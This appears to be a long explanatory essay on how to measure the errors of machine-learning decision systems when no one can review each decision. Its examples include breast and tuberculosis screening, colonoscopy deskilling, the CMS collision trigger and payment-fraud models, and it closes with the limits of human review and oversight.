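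Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI as no worse if the interval ruled out a rate 20% higher, which it narrowly did. This is good evidence that cutting the readings by nearly half did little harm. The difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

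Recall was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the standard group (262 of 355). But random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, and the AI group has 65 more on record. Chance may account for some of them. Others are probably cancers that women in the standard group also have but will discover at a later screening, or never. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

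It seems that radiologists with unlimited time would have found most of the same cancers, because a radiologist read every scan in the trial and the software only directed their attention. But some tumours may be impossible for them to see. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 of the women, radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in retrospect. In Norway, the software version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of the scans that preceded an interval cancer. Some of those tumours were probably visible but overlooked, so the figure doesn't prove that the software can detect tumours that radiologists cannot.

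### Moderating what people post

YouTube has long said that its users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. Just watching it all once would take about 146,000 people, each working 1,800 hours a year. Almost any of them could judge a single video if they knew the rules and the language.

Some content moderation software only repeats decisions that people have already made. When reviewers confirm that a picture shows child abuse, a program computes its digital fingerprint and blocks further copies. Other programs estimate how likely a new post is to break the rules. They often misjudge posts that would also confuse someone unfamiliar with the context, such as sarcasm, local slang, or a violent clip that one person shares as news and another as a threat.

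Moderation has no independent check like the sputum test. A post breaks the rules if people who understand the rules conclude that it does, and no later event will prove them wrong. A company therefore has to give the same post to several reviewers to learn how much they disagree. If they split evenly, it makes little sense to call the machine's answer an error. The company also has to sample both the posts it removed and those it left up, because checking only removed posts would reveal false positives but not the violations it missed.

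### Does the machine only fill a gap?

In some places, these systems do work that nobody would otherwise have done, as people who sell or fund them often argue. In *Scanned*, Min, Halton and colleagues (2025), who work for Médecins Sans Frontières, describe tuberculosis software as useful where radiologists and other expert readers are scarce. The fair comparison there is with the care patients would actually have received without the software. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* points out that clinicians with no training in X-rays sometimes have to interpret them without a radiologist to ask.

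In an invented example, an expert would spot 95 of every 100 cases, the software 90, and the clinic's doctor, who isn't trained to read X-rays, 60. The software's value depends on who would otherwise read the X-rays. It is slightly worse than an expert, but the clinic has no expert, and it is much better than the doctor. If the clinic would otherwise take no X-rays, even mediocre software might save lives.

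In Sweden the argument is weaker. Radiologists were already reading every scan twice, and the AI removed about 48,000 of those readings. Radiologists are in short supply, and demand for their work is growing. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, recent guidelines extend screening to more age groups. AJMC, a journal on managed care, quotes Gommers as saying that the time saved might shorten waiting times for patients. That depends on how hospitals use the time. They could instead employ fewer radiologists, and the AI would then have contributed to the shortage it was helping to relieve.

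Finding more patients also helps only if a laboratory can confirm the diagnosis and the patients can get the months of medicine they need. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people for tuberculosis in an area where 0.5% have it, using software that catches 90% of cases and flags 30% of everybody else. The software would flag 45 of the 50 people with tuberculosis and 2,985 people without it, and all 3,030 would need a sputum test. If the laboratory could handle only 500 tests, the programme would have to raise the software's threshold and miss more cases. The laboratory's capacity thus limits the number of flags, as the intervention budget does in payments, even if nobody chose it deliberately. In August 2025 the WHO still listed the lack of cheap and accurate screening tools as the main obstacle to screening on the scale required.

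### Whether doctors lose their skill

Experts can grade a machine's work only while they can still do the work without it. Whether they will keep that ability is now in question in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, small growths that can turn into cancer. In many trials, AI systems that mark suspected growths on the screen raise the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

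*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

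Experienced doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth within months, but there are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused all of the drop. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no record of how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths.

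Loss of skill alone doesn't easily explain another figure in the study. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they found before they ever used it. The difference could be due to chance, or something else, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI had already made the doctors in earlier trials' control groups worse, and that those trials therefore exaggerated its benefit.

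Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter on the study, argue that a doctor who leaves part of a task to a reliable tool may pay more attention to the rest. They consider this dangerous only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the tool breaks down or misleads them. They recommend regular periods with the AI switched off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis and that better trials should test it.

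Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. That last figure was no real improvement on the first once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Small losses remain possible, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors would allow a fall to about 23%.

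*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked one hospital in Japan for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, and adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

On balance, a drop as large and fast as the Polish one looks unlikely to be typical. But none of these doctors learned colonoscopy with AI from their first day. The question matters most for doctors who do, because if they have never searched a bowel unaided, they have no earlier skill to fall back on.

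### Signals that experts had not seen

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. They had trained it on images from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it correctly picked which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors look at such photographs every day but had not known that men's and women's eyes looked different in them.

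The finding has little medical use, since a clinic already knows the patient's sex. But because the patient's record contains the correct answer, a researcher can count the model's errors without knowing how it works. A panel of eye doctors could not have graded the model's answers, because they were guessing.

If today's experts fail at a task, that doesn't show that no human could ever do it. In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues examined which parts of the image such a network relied on and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Five of them held up on new images, including longer blood vessels and a darker area around the optic nerve in men. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance before the training and did much better after it.

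Heart disease is a more useful example. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a cheap test that takes a few minutes and records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Cardiologists can detect many disorders from an ECG, but they can't reliably tell how strongly the heart pumps. For that they use an ultrasound scan, which shows the heart moving. From the scan they measure the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the main chamber pushes out with each beat.

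In 2019, Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported training a network to predict ultrasound results from ECGs, using data from 44,959 patients who had had both tests. In 52,870 other patients, it caught 86.3% of those with a seriously low ejection fraction (35% or less) and correctly cleared 85.7% of the rest.

A cardiologist may not know what the model found in the trace, but she can order an ultrasound to check whether it was right. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a weak heart. The model would flag 17 of them and about 140 patients without one, so its precision would be only 11%. That is acceptable if the next step is a painless scan, since doctors would scan 157 patients instead of 1,000. But a flag alone would be a poor basis for starting treatment.

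Some of the false positives may have been early warnings. Among patients whose ultrasound was normal at the time, those the model had flagged were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as those it had not. An ultrasound can independently check the heart's present condition, but checking a prediction about its future requires years of follow-up.

A trial of this model in ordinary practice shows again how much depends on what happens after it flags a patient. In 2021 Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues reported on 22,641 patients of 120 primary care teams, half of which received the model's results. Doctors in those teams diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% in the other teams. But only about half of their flagged patients had an ultrasound to check the warning.

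### Collisions that nobody will ever see

At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, bunches of protons cross inside the CMS detector up to 40 million times a second. Each crossing can produce dozens of collisions, and no computer could store all the data. The experiment therefore uses a trigger, a system that decides which crossings to keep and permanently discards the rest. In the first stage, specialised chips decide in about four microseconds and pass on roughly 1 crossing in 400. A second stage examines these in more detail and saves a few thousand a second.

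Most of the trigger consists of rules that physicists wrote, such as keeping any crossing that produces a particle of a certain type with enough energy. A physicist could apply the same rule to a recorded crossing by hand, so this part of the trigger substitutes for experts but works far faster. However, such rules can only select the kinds of crossings that somebody thought to look for.

In 2024 CMS began using a model called AXOL1TL to flag unusual crossings. Its designers trained a network to compress each ordinary crossing into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Such a network does well on common patterns and badly on strange ones, so it can be the basis for a score of how unusual a crossing is. The version on the chips runs in about 50 billionths of a second. The physicists set the threshold to limit the share of recording capacity the model uses, much as a payment company sets one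 to stay within its intervention budget.

Experts can't easily grade these choices because there is no agreed answer for how unusual a collision is. A high score may come from a new particle, a rare but familiar process or a faulty sensor. Physicists can study the crossings the model saved, but not those it discarded.

For this reason CMS also keeps a small random sample of crossings, whatever the trigger would have done with them. Physicists can run the trigger on this sample and see what it would have thrown away. This works well for common events but not for rare ones. Suppose a new particle appeared in 1 crossing in 10 billion, which at full rate would be about once every four minutes. A random sample of one crossing in a million would include such a crossing about once in eight years of continuous running. Physicists therefore also simulate particles that theories predict and measure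 how many the trigger would keep, but they can't do this for particles that no one has imagined.

### Where payment fraud belongs

Card fraud has something in common with all of these. An investigator with the file and a free afternoon could settle many of the cases that a model gets wrong by phoning the cardholder. In those cases the model replaces investigators who would act too late. Other frauds show up only as faint links between thousands of accounts. An investigator would probably do worse than the model on these, though Ant International's trial didn't test investigators.

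Chargebacks give fraud teams an independent check, as the ultrasound does for the ECG, but only on payments that went through. A blocked payment leaves no such evidence, much like a discarded collision. Letting through a random sample of the payments that would otherwise be blocked serves the same purpose as the physicists' sample of crossings, except that the company has to pay for the frauds in it.

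## Measuring whether decisions are right when nobody can review them one by one

A payment company can't have people check billions of decisions, but it can later count how many of the payments it approved turned out to be fraud. This works even if nobody understands how the model scores payments. However, the count is only as accurate as the labels that record whether each payment was fraudulent. Those labels arrive late, are often wrong, and don't exist for payments the system blocked.

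### Waiting for the labels

A fraud appears in a company's records only after the cardholder notices and disputes it and the bank processes the dispute. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *TRIDENT-Seq*, a companion to their paper on Ant International's larger model. They looked at payments from April and May 2026 and the chargebacks that had arrived by 26 October.

| Days after the payment | Share of those chargebacks that had arrived |
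|---|---|
| 30 | 64% |
| 60 | 85% |
| 90 | 94% |
| 120 | 99% |

A company that counts chargebacks after 30 days will miss more than a third of them. If it knows the usual pattern of delays, it can correct for this by estimating that 640 chargebacks after 30 days will eventually become about 1,000. The correction works only while the pattern holds. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an estimate is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model and the true label, but can be biased otherwise. For example, if subtle frauds take longer to discover than crude ones, an early count will make a model that misses the subtle ones look better than it is.

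Even an unbiased estimate may come too late to be useful. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested fraud models on nine weeks of payments from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The number of frauds rose from 90 in the seventh week to 235 in the eighth, and 206 of those 235 belonged to one coordinated attack. The researchers released each week's labels two weeks late to roughly imitate real delays, so the labels from the attack became available only after the test had ended, too late for any model to learn from them.

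### Labels that are wrong

A dispute doesn't prove fraud. Some cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves because they don't recognise the shop's name on the statement, regret the purchase, or want to keep the goods without paying. People in payments call this friendly fraud or first-party misuse. Dodd, in *Why disputes and fraud aren't the same thing*, points out that a hijacked account and a false dispute can produce identical chargeback records. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Investigating them all, at half an hour each, would keep about 29,000 people busy all year.

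Nobody knows how many disputes are false. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,278 merchant professionals in 37 countries, according to the Merchant Risk Council (2026), the trade association that co-published it. The merchants attributed 17% of fraudulent disputes to first-party misuse. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 highlights gap in friendly fraud estimates* reports a survey by Chargebacks911, a company that sells help with disputes, in which merchants put friendly fraud at 43.8% of their chargebacks. The two surveys count different things, and both rely on merchants' own estimates.

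This uncertainty carries over to the model's measured performance. Suppose the records show 1,000 frauds, but some are honest purchases that customers later disputed. A model catches 80% of the real frauds and correctly flags none of the honest purchases. If 17% of the labels are false, 830 of the frauds are real and the model catches 664 of them, so its recall appears to be 66%. If 43.8% are false, its recall appears to be 45%, although its true recall is 80% in both cases. False labels can also make the next model worse by teaching it to treat ordinary purchases as fraud.

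Labels can also be wrong because nobody reported a fraud. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a paper on fraud rings, includes a case in which the labels were only about 10% complete. With labels this incomplete, a company could count most of the fraud its model catches as false alarms.

### Blocked payments never get a label

Blocked payments are never labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, so a company's records don't show how many of its refusals were mistakes. In Visa's survey, 65% of merchants estimated that between 2% and 10% of their online orders were false positives. That is at least 20 times the 0.1% that Stripe gives for its own filter. Merchants use different tools and may define a false positive differently, but the gap also shows how little anyone knows about how often payments are refused by mistake.

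The missing labels also distort the next model. Michael Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2015 talk about Stripe's fraud models, describes this problem, and his 2018 talk of the same title gives more detail. In his account, Stripe trained a model at the end of 2013 and began to block every payment with a score above 50. A year later it trained a new model in the same way on newer data, and the new model did much worse, both in tests and in use. The main cause was that the old model had been blocking payments all year, which left those payments without labels. Fraudsters had also changed their tactics, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

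Suppose 800 of 1,000 frauds have obvious signs and the other 200 are subtle. The old model blocks the 800, so the new model's training data contain only the 200 subtle ones. A new model that learned to catch all of these and nothing else would have 100% recall on the company's records. But if the company switched off the old model, the obvious frauds would get through and the new model's recall would be 20%. The records can also make a good model look bad, because the only frauds in them are the hardest to catch.

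Mistakes against honest customers can last indefinitely. If a model blocks every large order sent to a particular town, the company never finds out that most of them were honest. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where courts learn whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases him. It also proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from where it would settle if every outcome were known. This can happen even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

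One response is to estimate the missing labels, a method lenders call reject inference. Tan and colleagues use payments just below the blocking level as a guide to those just above it. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for eBay on 2.06 million labelled payments and 3.91 million blocked ones. In place of the missing labels for blocked payments, they used a rule based mainly on the risk scores of eBay's newest model. When they set the model they trained to catch 80% of fraud by value, 55% of the money it stopped was fraudulent, compared with 50% for a version trained only on labelled payments.

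This is an improvement, but precision can be calculated only for payments that have labels, so the test can't show whether the estimates for the blocked payments were right. If the newest model is wrong about a group of customers whose payments eBay always blocks, its scores will pass the mistake on.

### Letting some blocked payments through

Manapat's remedy is to release a small random share of the blocked payments, much as physicists at CMS keep a random sample of collisions.

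Suppose a system marks 100,000 payments for blocking. The company releases 5% of them at random, and after a few months 3,000 of the 5,000 released payments have turned out to be fraud. The system's precision is therefore about 60%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The other 2,000 released payments were honest. Each released payment stands for 20 marked ones, so about 40,000 of the 100,000 were honest, and the company blocked about 38,000 of those.

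The company can also estimate recall. Say the system let another 900,000 payments through in the ordinary way, and 10,000 of them were fraud. The 3,000 released frauds represent 60,000, so the system identified 60,000 of 70,000 frauds, a recall of 86%. If the company forgot to multiply by 20, it would count 3,000 out of 13,000 and conclude that its recall was 23%.

The general rule is to weight each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. A fraudulent payment with a chance of release p adds 1/p to the total if the company releases it and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it adds p × 1/p = 1. Every fraud therefore counts once on average, including those that the company never released. The company can use the same weights to train its next model, which then learns from something close to the full range of fraud.

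The chance of release can vary with a payment's score. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud, so releasing it costs money and reveals little. Manapat recommends releasing more of the payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores.

The company can also use the released payments to see what would happen at a threshold it has never used. This table adapts an example from Manapat's 2018 talk, in which the system blocks payments with scores above 50.

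| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Honest |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| 60 | 25% | 4 | Honest |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

Payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. Fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5 out of 6, or 83%. If the company raised the threshold to 62, precision would be 100% and recall would stay at 83%. Four payments are too few for a real estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for a larger sample.

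Large weights make the estimates unstable. If the company releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment has a weight of 10,000. In the earlier example, one such payment that proved fraudulent would raise the estimated number of identified frauds from 60,000 to 70,000. Stripe calculated precision and recall over the previous 90 days, and the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left that period.

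Repeated attempts also cause problems. A fraudster who tries ten times, with a 5% chance of release each time, has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. And because the attempts aren't independent, the usual margin of error would be too small. Manapat solves this by making one random choice for the whole checkout session, then releasing or blocking every attempt in it.

### Who pays for the released fraud

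In the example, the company let 3,000 frauds through on purpose, which would cost $300,000 at $100 each. Manapat suggests that a risk team might instead set a budget, such as $10,000 a month, which would cover the losses from about 100 frauds. If 60% of released payments were fraudulent, the company could release roughly 167 of them, and the margin of error would grow from 1.4 to 7.4 percentage points.

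The merchant usually bears the loss first, because a chargeback takes back the money for goods that the merchant may already have sent. But the payment company learns from the loss, and all its other merchants benefit from a better model. It would be fair for the payment company to reimburse the merchant, since it chose to release the payment. The cardholder never agreed to take part either. She gets her money back only if she notices the fraud and disputes it, and she also has to replace her card.

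If the company never released any of the payments it blocked, it would not know that about 40,000 of them were honest, and it would have little reason to change the system. Releasing a small number and reimbursing everyone who loses money therefore seems easier to defend than never checking. This argument is much weaker for bank transfers, where the victim may lose her savings for good. A bank that suspects fraud can instead hold the transfer and phone the customer.

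A company could also reduce the cost by releasing only small payments, but large payments would then have no chance of release and couldn't be given a weight. The company would learn nothing from the sample about large payments, where a wrongful refusal may do the most harm.

A clinic that uses software to screen for tuberculosis can estimate how many cases the software misses by giving sputum tests to a random sample of people with low scores. This doesn't expose anyone to the disease, but it takes some laboratory time, and the clinic may struggle to spare the tests.

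### Comparing a new model with the old one

Before a company lets a new model make decisions, it can score the same payments with both the new model and the old one, but act only on the old model's scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes this as standard practice at large payment processors. Running the new model this way reveals crashes, slow responses and strange scores before they can affect a customer.

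Running a new model silently alongside the old one can't show which is better, because the old model still determines which payments get labels. If the old model blocks a payment that the new one would approve, nobody finds out which was right. Randomly releasing some blocked payments helps fill this gap. Ant International avoided the gap in the first stage of its trial by running all the models silently, so none of them affected which payments went through.

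A randomised comparison uses totals, so the company doesn't need to know whether any particular refusal was right. It assigns customers at random to the old or the new model and adds up the losses in each group. If the new model wrongly refuses fewer people, more payments will succeed in its group without a matching rise in fraud.

But such differences can be hard to detect. Suppose each group makes a million payments and about 90% of them succeed. Chance alone could make the two success rates differ by about 0.08 percentage points. If the new model avoided 1,000 wrongful refusals, the difference would be 0.1 points, just outside that range. Fraud losses also vary widely. Chargebacks fell by roughly 28% in Ant's trial, and Han and colleagues give an approximate 95% confidence interval of 11% to 42%. The new model very probably reduced losses, but by an uncertain amount.

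What the company randomises also matters. Han and colleagues assigned each payment separately, so a fraudster the new model refused could try again and reach an older model. The resulting loss would count against the older model, which could make it look worse than if it handled all the payments. Assigning each customer or device to one model reduces this problem, although a fraudster can change those too.

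### Watching for change before the labels arrive

A company may not find out for months that a model it is using has stopped working well. Solozobov calls this delay the blind period. In the meantime, companies look for drift, a change in the payments or in how they relate to fraud.

A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the spread of scores today with the spread in an earlier period. The company divides the scores into bands. For each band, e is the share of payments in the earlier period and a is the share now. The index is a sum over all the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm:

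**PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a / e)**

If nothing has changed, every term is zero. A rise or fall in any share adds a positive amount. Companies often treat a value above 0.2 as a sign of a significant shift.

| Score band | Earlier share (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 0.012 |
| Medium | 9% | 17% | 0.051 |
| High | 1% | 3% | 0.022 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.085 |

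The share of high-risk payments has tripled, but the index is still well below 0.2. In fraud detection, the important changes often affect a small share of payments, so a measure of the whole population can easily miss them. Solozobov notes that the 0.2 threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate. The index can also give false alarms when shopping habits change each December, because the model may handle the change well.

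Some drift can't be detected without labels. If fraudsters learn to make payments that look exactly like ordinary ones, the distribution of payments and scores may stay the same while more of the payments are fraudulent. Solozobov tested this on a public set of about 590,000 online payments, with artificial changes and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of drift measures detected every change in the mix of payments, but it didn't detect a change in which payments were fraudulent when the mix stayed the same. More unlabeled data wouldn't help, because it would look the same before and after such a change.

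A company can also estimate a model's errors from the model's own risk scores. If the model gives each of 1,000 approved payments a 2% risk of fraud, the company should expect 20 frauds. But this assumes that the scores are still accurate, which is what the company wants to find out. According to Solozobov, when fraud has changed, such estimates usually make a model look better than it is.

### How many clean checks are enough

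For some systems, experts can check a random sample of decisions. If they find no errors in n cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is the upper limit given by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases are all correct is (1 − p)^n. For a small p this is close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. The limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn is about 3 at the limit, so p is about 3/n.

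To show that a system makes fewer than one error in 10,000 decisions, reviewers must check 30,000 decisions and find no errors. At a minute each, these checks would take 500 hours, which is manageable. A limit of one error in a million would require 3 million checks with no errors, or a year's work for 28 people. If reviewers find one error, they need to check about 47,000 decisions instead of 30,000 to support the one-in-10,000 limit.

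Even a very low error rate can mean many errors. An error rate of one in 10,000 across 300 billion payments a year would mean 30 million mistakes.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. For a decision that no expert can judge, reviewers can't use the rule until they have a reliable label. The result applies only to the version of the model they checked, under the conditions at the time. A company that retrains its model every week can't simply count a year of clean checks as evidence about the latest version.

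### Groups hidden in the average

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a system wrongly blocks 1% of payments by a group that makes up 1% of customers, and 0.10% of payments by everyone else. If all customers pay equally often, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.10% + 0.01 × 1%, or 0.109%, compared with 0.10% without the group's extra errors. A manager who watched only the overall rate would probably dismiss the difference.

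The people affected would notice it much more. Someone who makes 500 card payments a year would have about one wrongly refused every two years at the normal rate, but about five every year at the higher rate. Because the model reacts to unusual behaviour, the refusals may also come at the worst times, such as when a person is travelling or has just moved house.

An error-free random sample offers little protection here, because a sample of 30,000 customer payments would include only about 300 from the small group. Even if all 300 were correct, the rule of three would only put the group's error rate below 1%. To get the same limit of one in 10,000 for this group, reviewers would have to check 30,000 of its payments and find no errors. They can sample more payments from the group and weight the results to correct the overall figure, as with the released payments.

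But a company can do this only if it knows who belongs to the group. It may know a customer's age and address but not her ethnicity, disability or immigration status, and she may not want it to know. Privacy law can also limit what it may collect. Leaving such facts out of the model doesn't prevent unequal treatment, because other details, such as a postcode or a short payment history, may be closely linked to them.

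Some companies could guess group membership from surnames or postcodes, but wrong guesses hide part of the difference. If half the people a company places in the group don't belong to it, their combined rate of wrongful refusal is 0.55% instead of 1%. The group would seem to be wrongly refused about five and a half times as often as everyone else, when the true figure is ten times. A company could instead ask a sample of customers for the information and store it separately from the payment system, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

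Companies can at least start by measuring error rates for the groups they already record, such as new customers, people with foreign cards or people who rarely shop online. Qu and colleagues, for example, trained a model for eBay using different thresholds for different groups of buyers. For the blocked payments in the training data, the training rule favoured blocking above a score of 0.45 for buyers in the highest-risk group, but only above 0.70 for buyers in a low-risk group. The difference may reflect real differences in fraud, but it encourages the model to be stricter with honest buyers in the high-risk group. Only separate error rates for each group would show how many of these honest buyers the model refuses.

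### What results can't show

Measuring outcomes works best for frequent mistakes that are soon discovered, and is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose a faulty update blocked every card payment in a country for one hour. Over a year, this would raise the rate of wrongful refusals from 0.10% to about 0.11%, roughly the same increase as the hidden group caused in the earlier example. But blocking all card payments for an hour does far more harm than the same number of refusals spread over a year.

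A clean record is weak evidence that such events are unlikely. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a system that has run for ten years without a disaster could still have a yearly risk as high as one in four. Billions of successful payments don't lower that figure much, because a faulty update would affect them all together, so they aren't independent tests of it. Engineers have to look for such failures in advance by simulating them, and limit the damage they could do.

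A trial that lasts only a few months can also miss slow harms. A customer whose card keeps being wrongly refused may go back to cash or stop shopping online. Her payments then disappear from the data, and the measured rate of wrongful refusals falls because one of the people they hurt most has left. The MASAI trial of breast screening was similarly limited because it didn't measure deaths.

Other harms go unrecorded because nobody reports them. A victim may not report a payment that a scammer persuaded them to make. Some fraudsters invent a customer, so there is no real cardholder to dispute the payment. Surveys can reveal some of these losses, but they rarely identify the payment involved, so the company still has no label to learn from.

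## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A company can use error rates to measure how well its system performs, but a person has to look at a case to correct a mistake in it. Reviewers can work from several positions, and each lets them see different mistakes.

| Position | Mistakes the person can correct | Mistakes the person misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before each decision | Any, before it does harm | Those that take longer to find than the time allows |
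| Over a queue of flagged cases | False positives | Harmful cases that the system let through |
| Over a random sample | Those in the sample, usually after they have taken effect | Almost all individual mistakes, though the sample shows how common they are |
| On appeal | Those that somebody notices and contests | Those that nobody contests |
| Over the system's rules | Bad thresholds, budgets and goals | Individual cases |

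*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "over the loop" for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance. They have weeks to think about the totals but don't see individual decisions.

Samples and appeals usually come too late to prevent harm. The EDPS warns that people outside a sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, and suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. Ben Green points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already hurt, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to complain. A customer whose card is wrongly declined at a till will rarely report it if she can use another card, so the mistake stays uncorrected.

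### How much a queue can hold

If Visa flagged 0.5% of its payments for review, about 14,000 reviewers could spend a minute on each. But a minute is barely long enough to read the record. Five minutes would let a reviewer study the card's history and perhaps phone the customer:

- 1.5 billion cases at 5 minutes each take 7.5 billion minutes, or 125 million hours.
- 125 million hours divided by 1,800 hours per employee is about 69,000 full-time reviewers.

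That is twice as many people as Visa employs. At $50,000 a year each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, or $2.30 a case. A company willing to pay for only 14,000 reviewers would have to limit review to 0.1% of payments.

Even 69,000 reviewers would never see the fraud that the model missed, which was about 70% of the total in Ant International's trial.

Reviewers can, however, correct many of the model's mistakes among the payments in the queue. If fraud were as common as at Stripe, only about 6 of every 100 payments that Ant's model flags would be fraudulent. Suppose the system would refuse all 100 without review, and a reviewer judges 80% of the honest payments and 80% of the frauds correctly. She would approve about 75 honest payments and about one fraudulent one. If a false decline costs $10 and a missed fraud costs $100, she would save about $750, lose about $120 to fraud and cost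 $230 in wages. Accuracy of 80% is enough to justify her wages here because most of the flagged payments are honest.

This works only where the payment can wait. An online shop can hold a parcel for an hour while somebody checks the order, but a petrol station can't keep a driver waiting that long.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on the use of algorithms by governments. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must be free to disagree with the machine, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rely on abilities that most people don't have.

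An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by employing someone who approves everything. Letting reviewers overrule a system doesn't help if they overrule it in the wrong cases. Green cites a study of the London police in which officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States tend to err in the other direction, often overruling a program's advice to release a defendant before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, and studies have found that people still trust automated advice too much even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

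Green's second objection is that oversight policies make bad systems respectable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the judge exercised discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show it to the judge if it may not change any. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to correct for any problems.

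Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at Oxford, says in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human can't oversee the system effectively, the trust is misplaced, and the reviewer may also take the blame when something goes wrong.

Green wants an agency to show by experiment, before it adopts a system, that people can oversee it and that decisions improve as a result. The agency would publish this evidence, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. He thinks officials who don't trust a system without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it.

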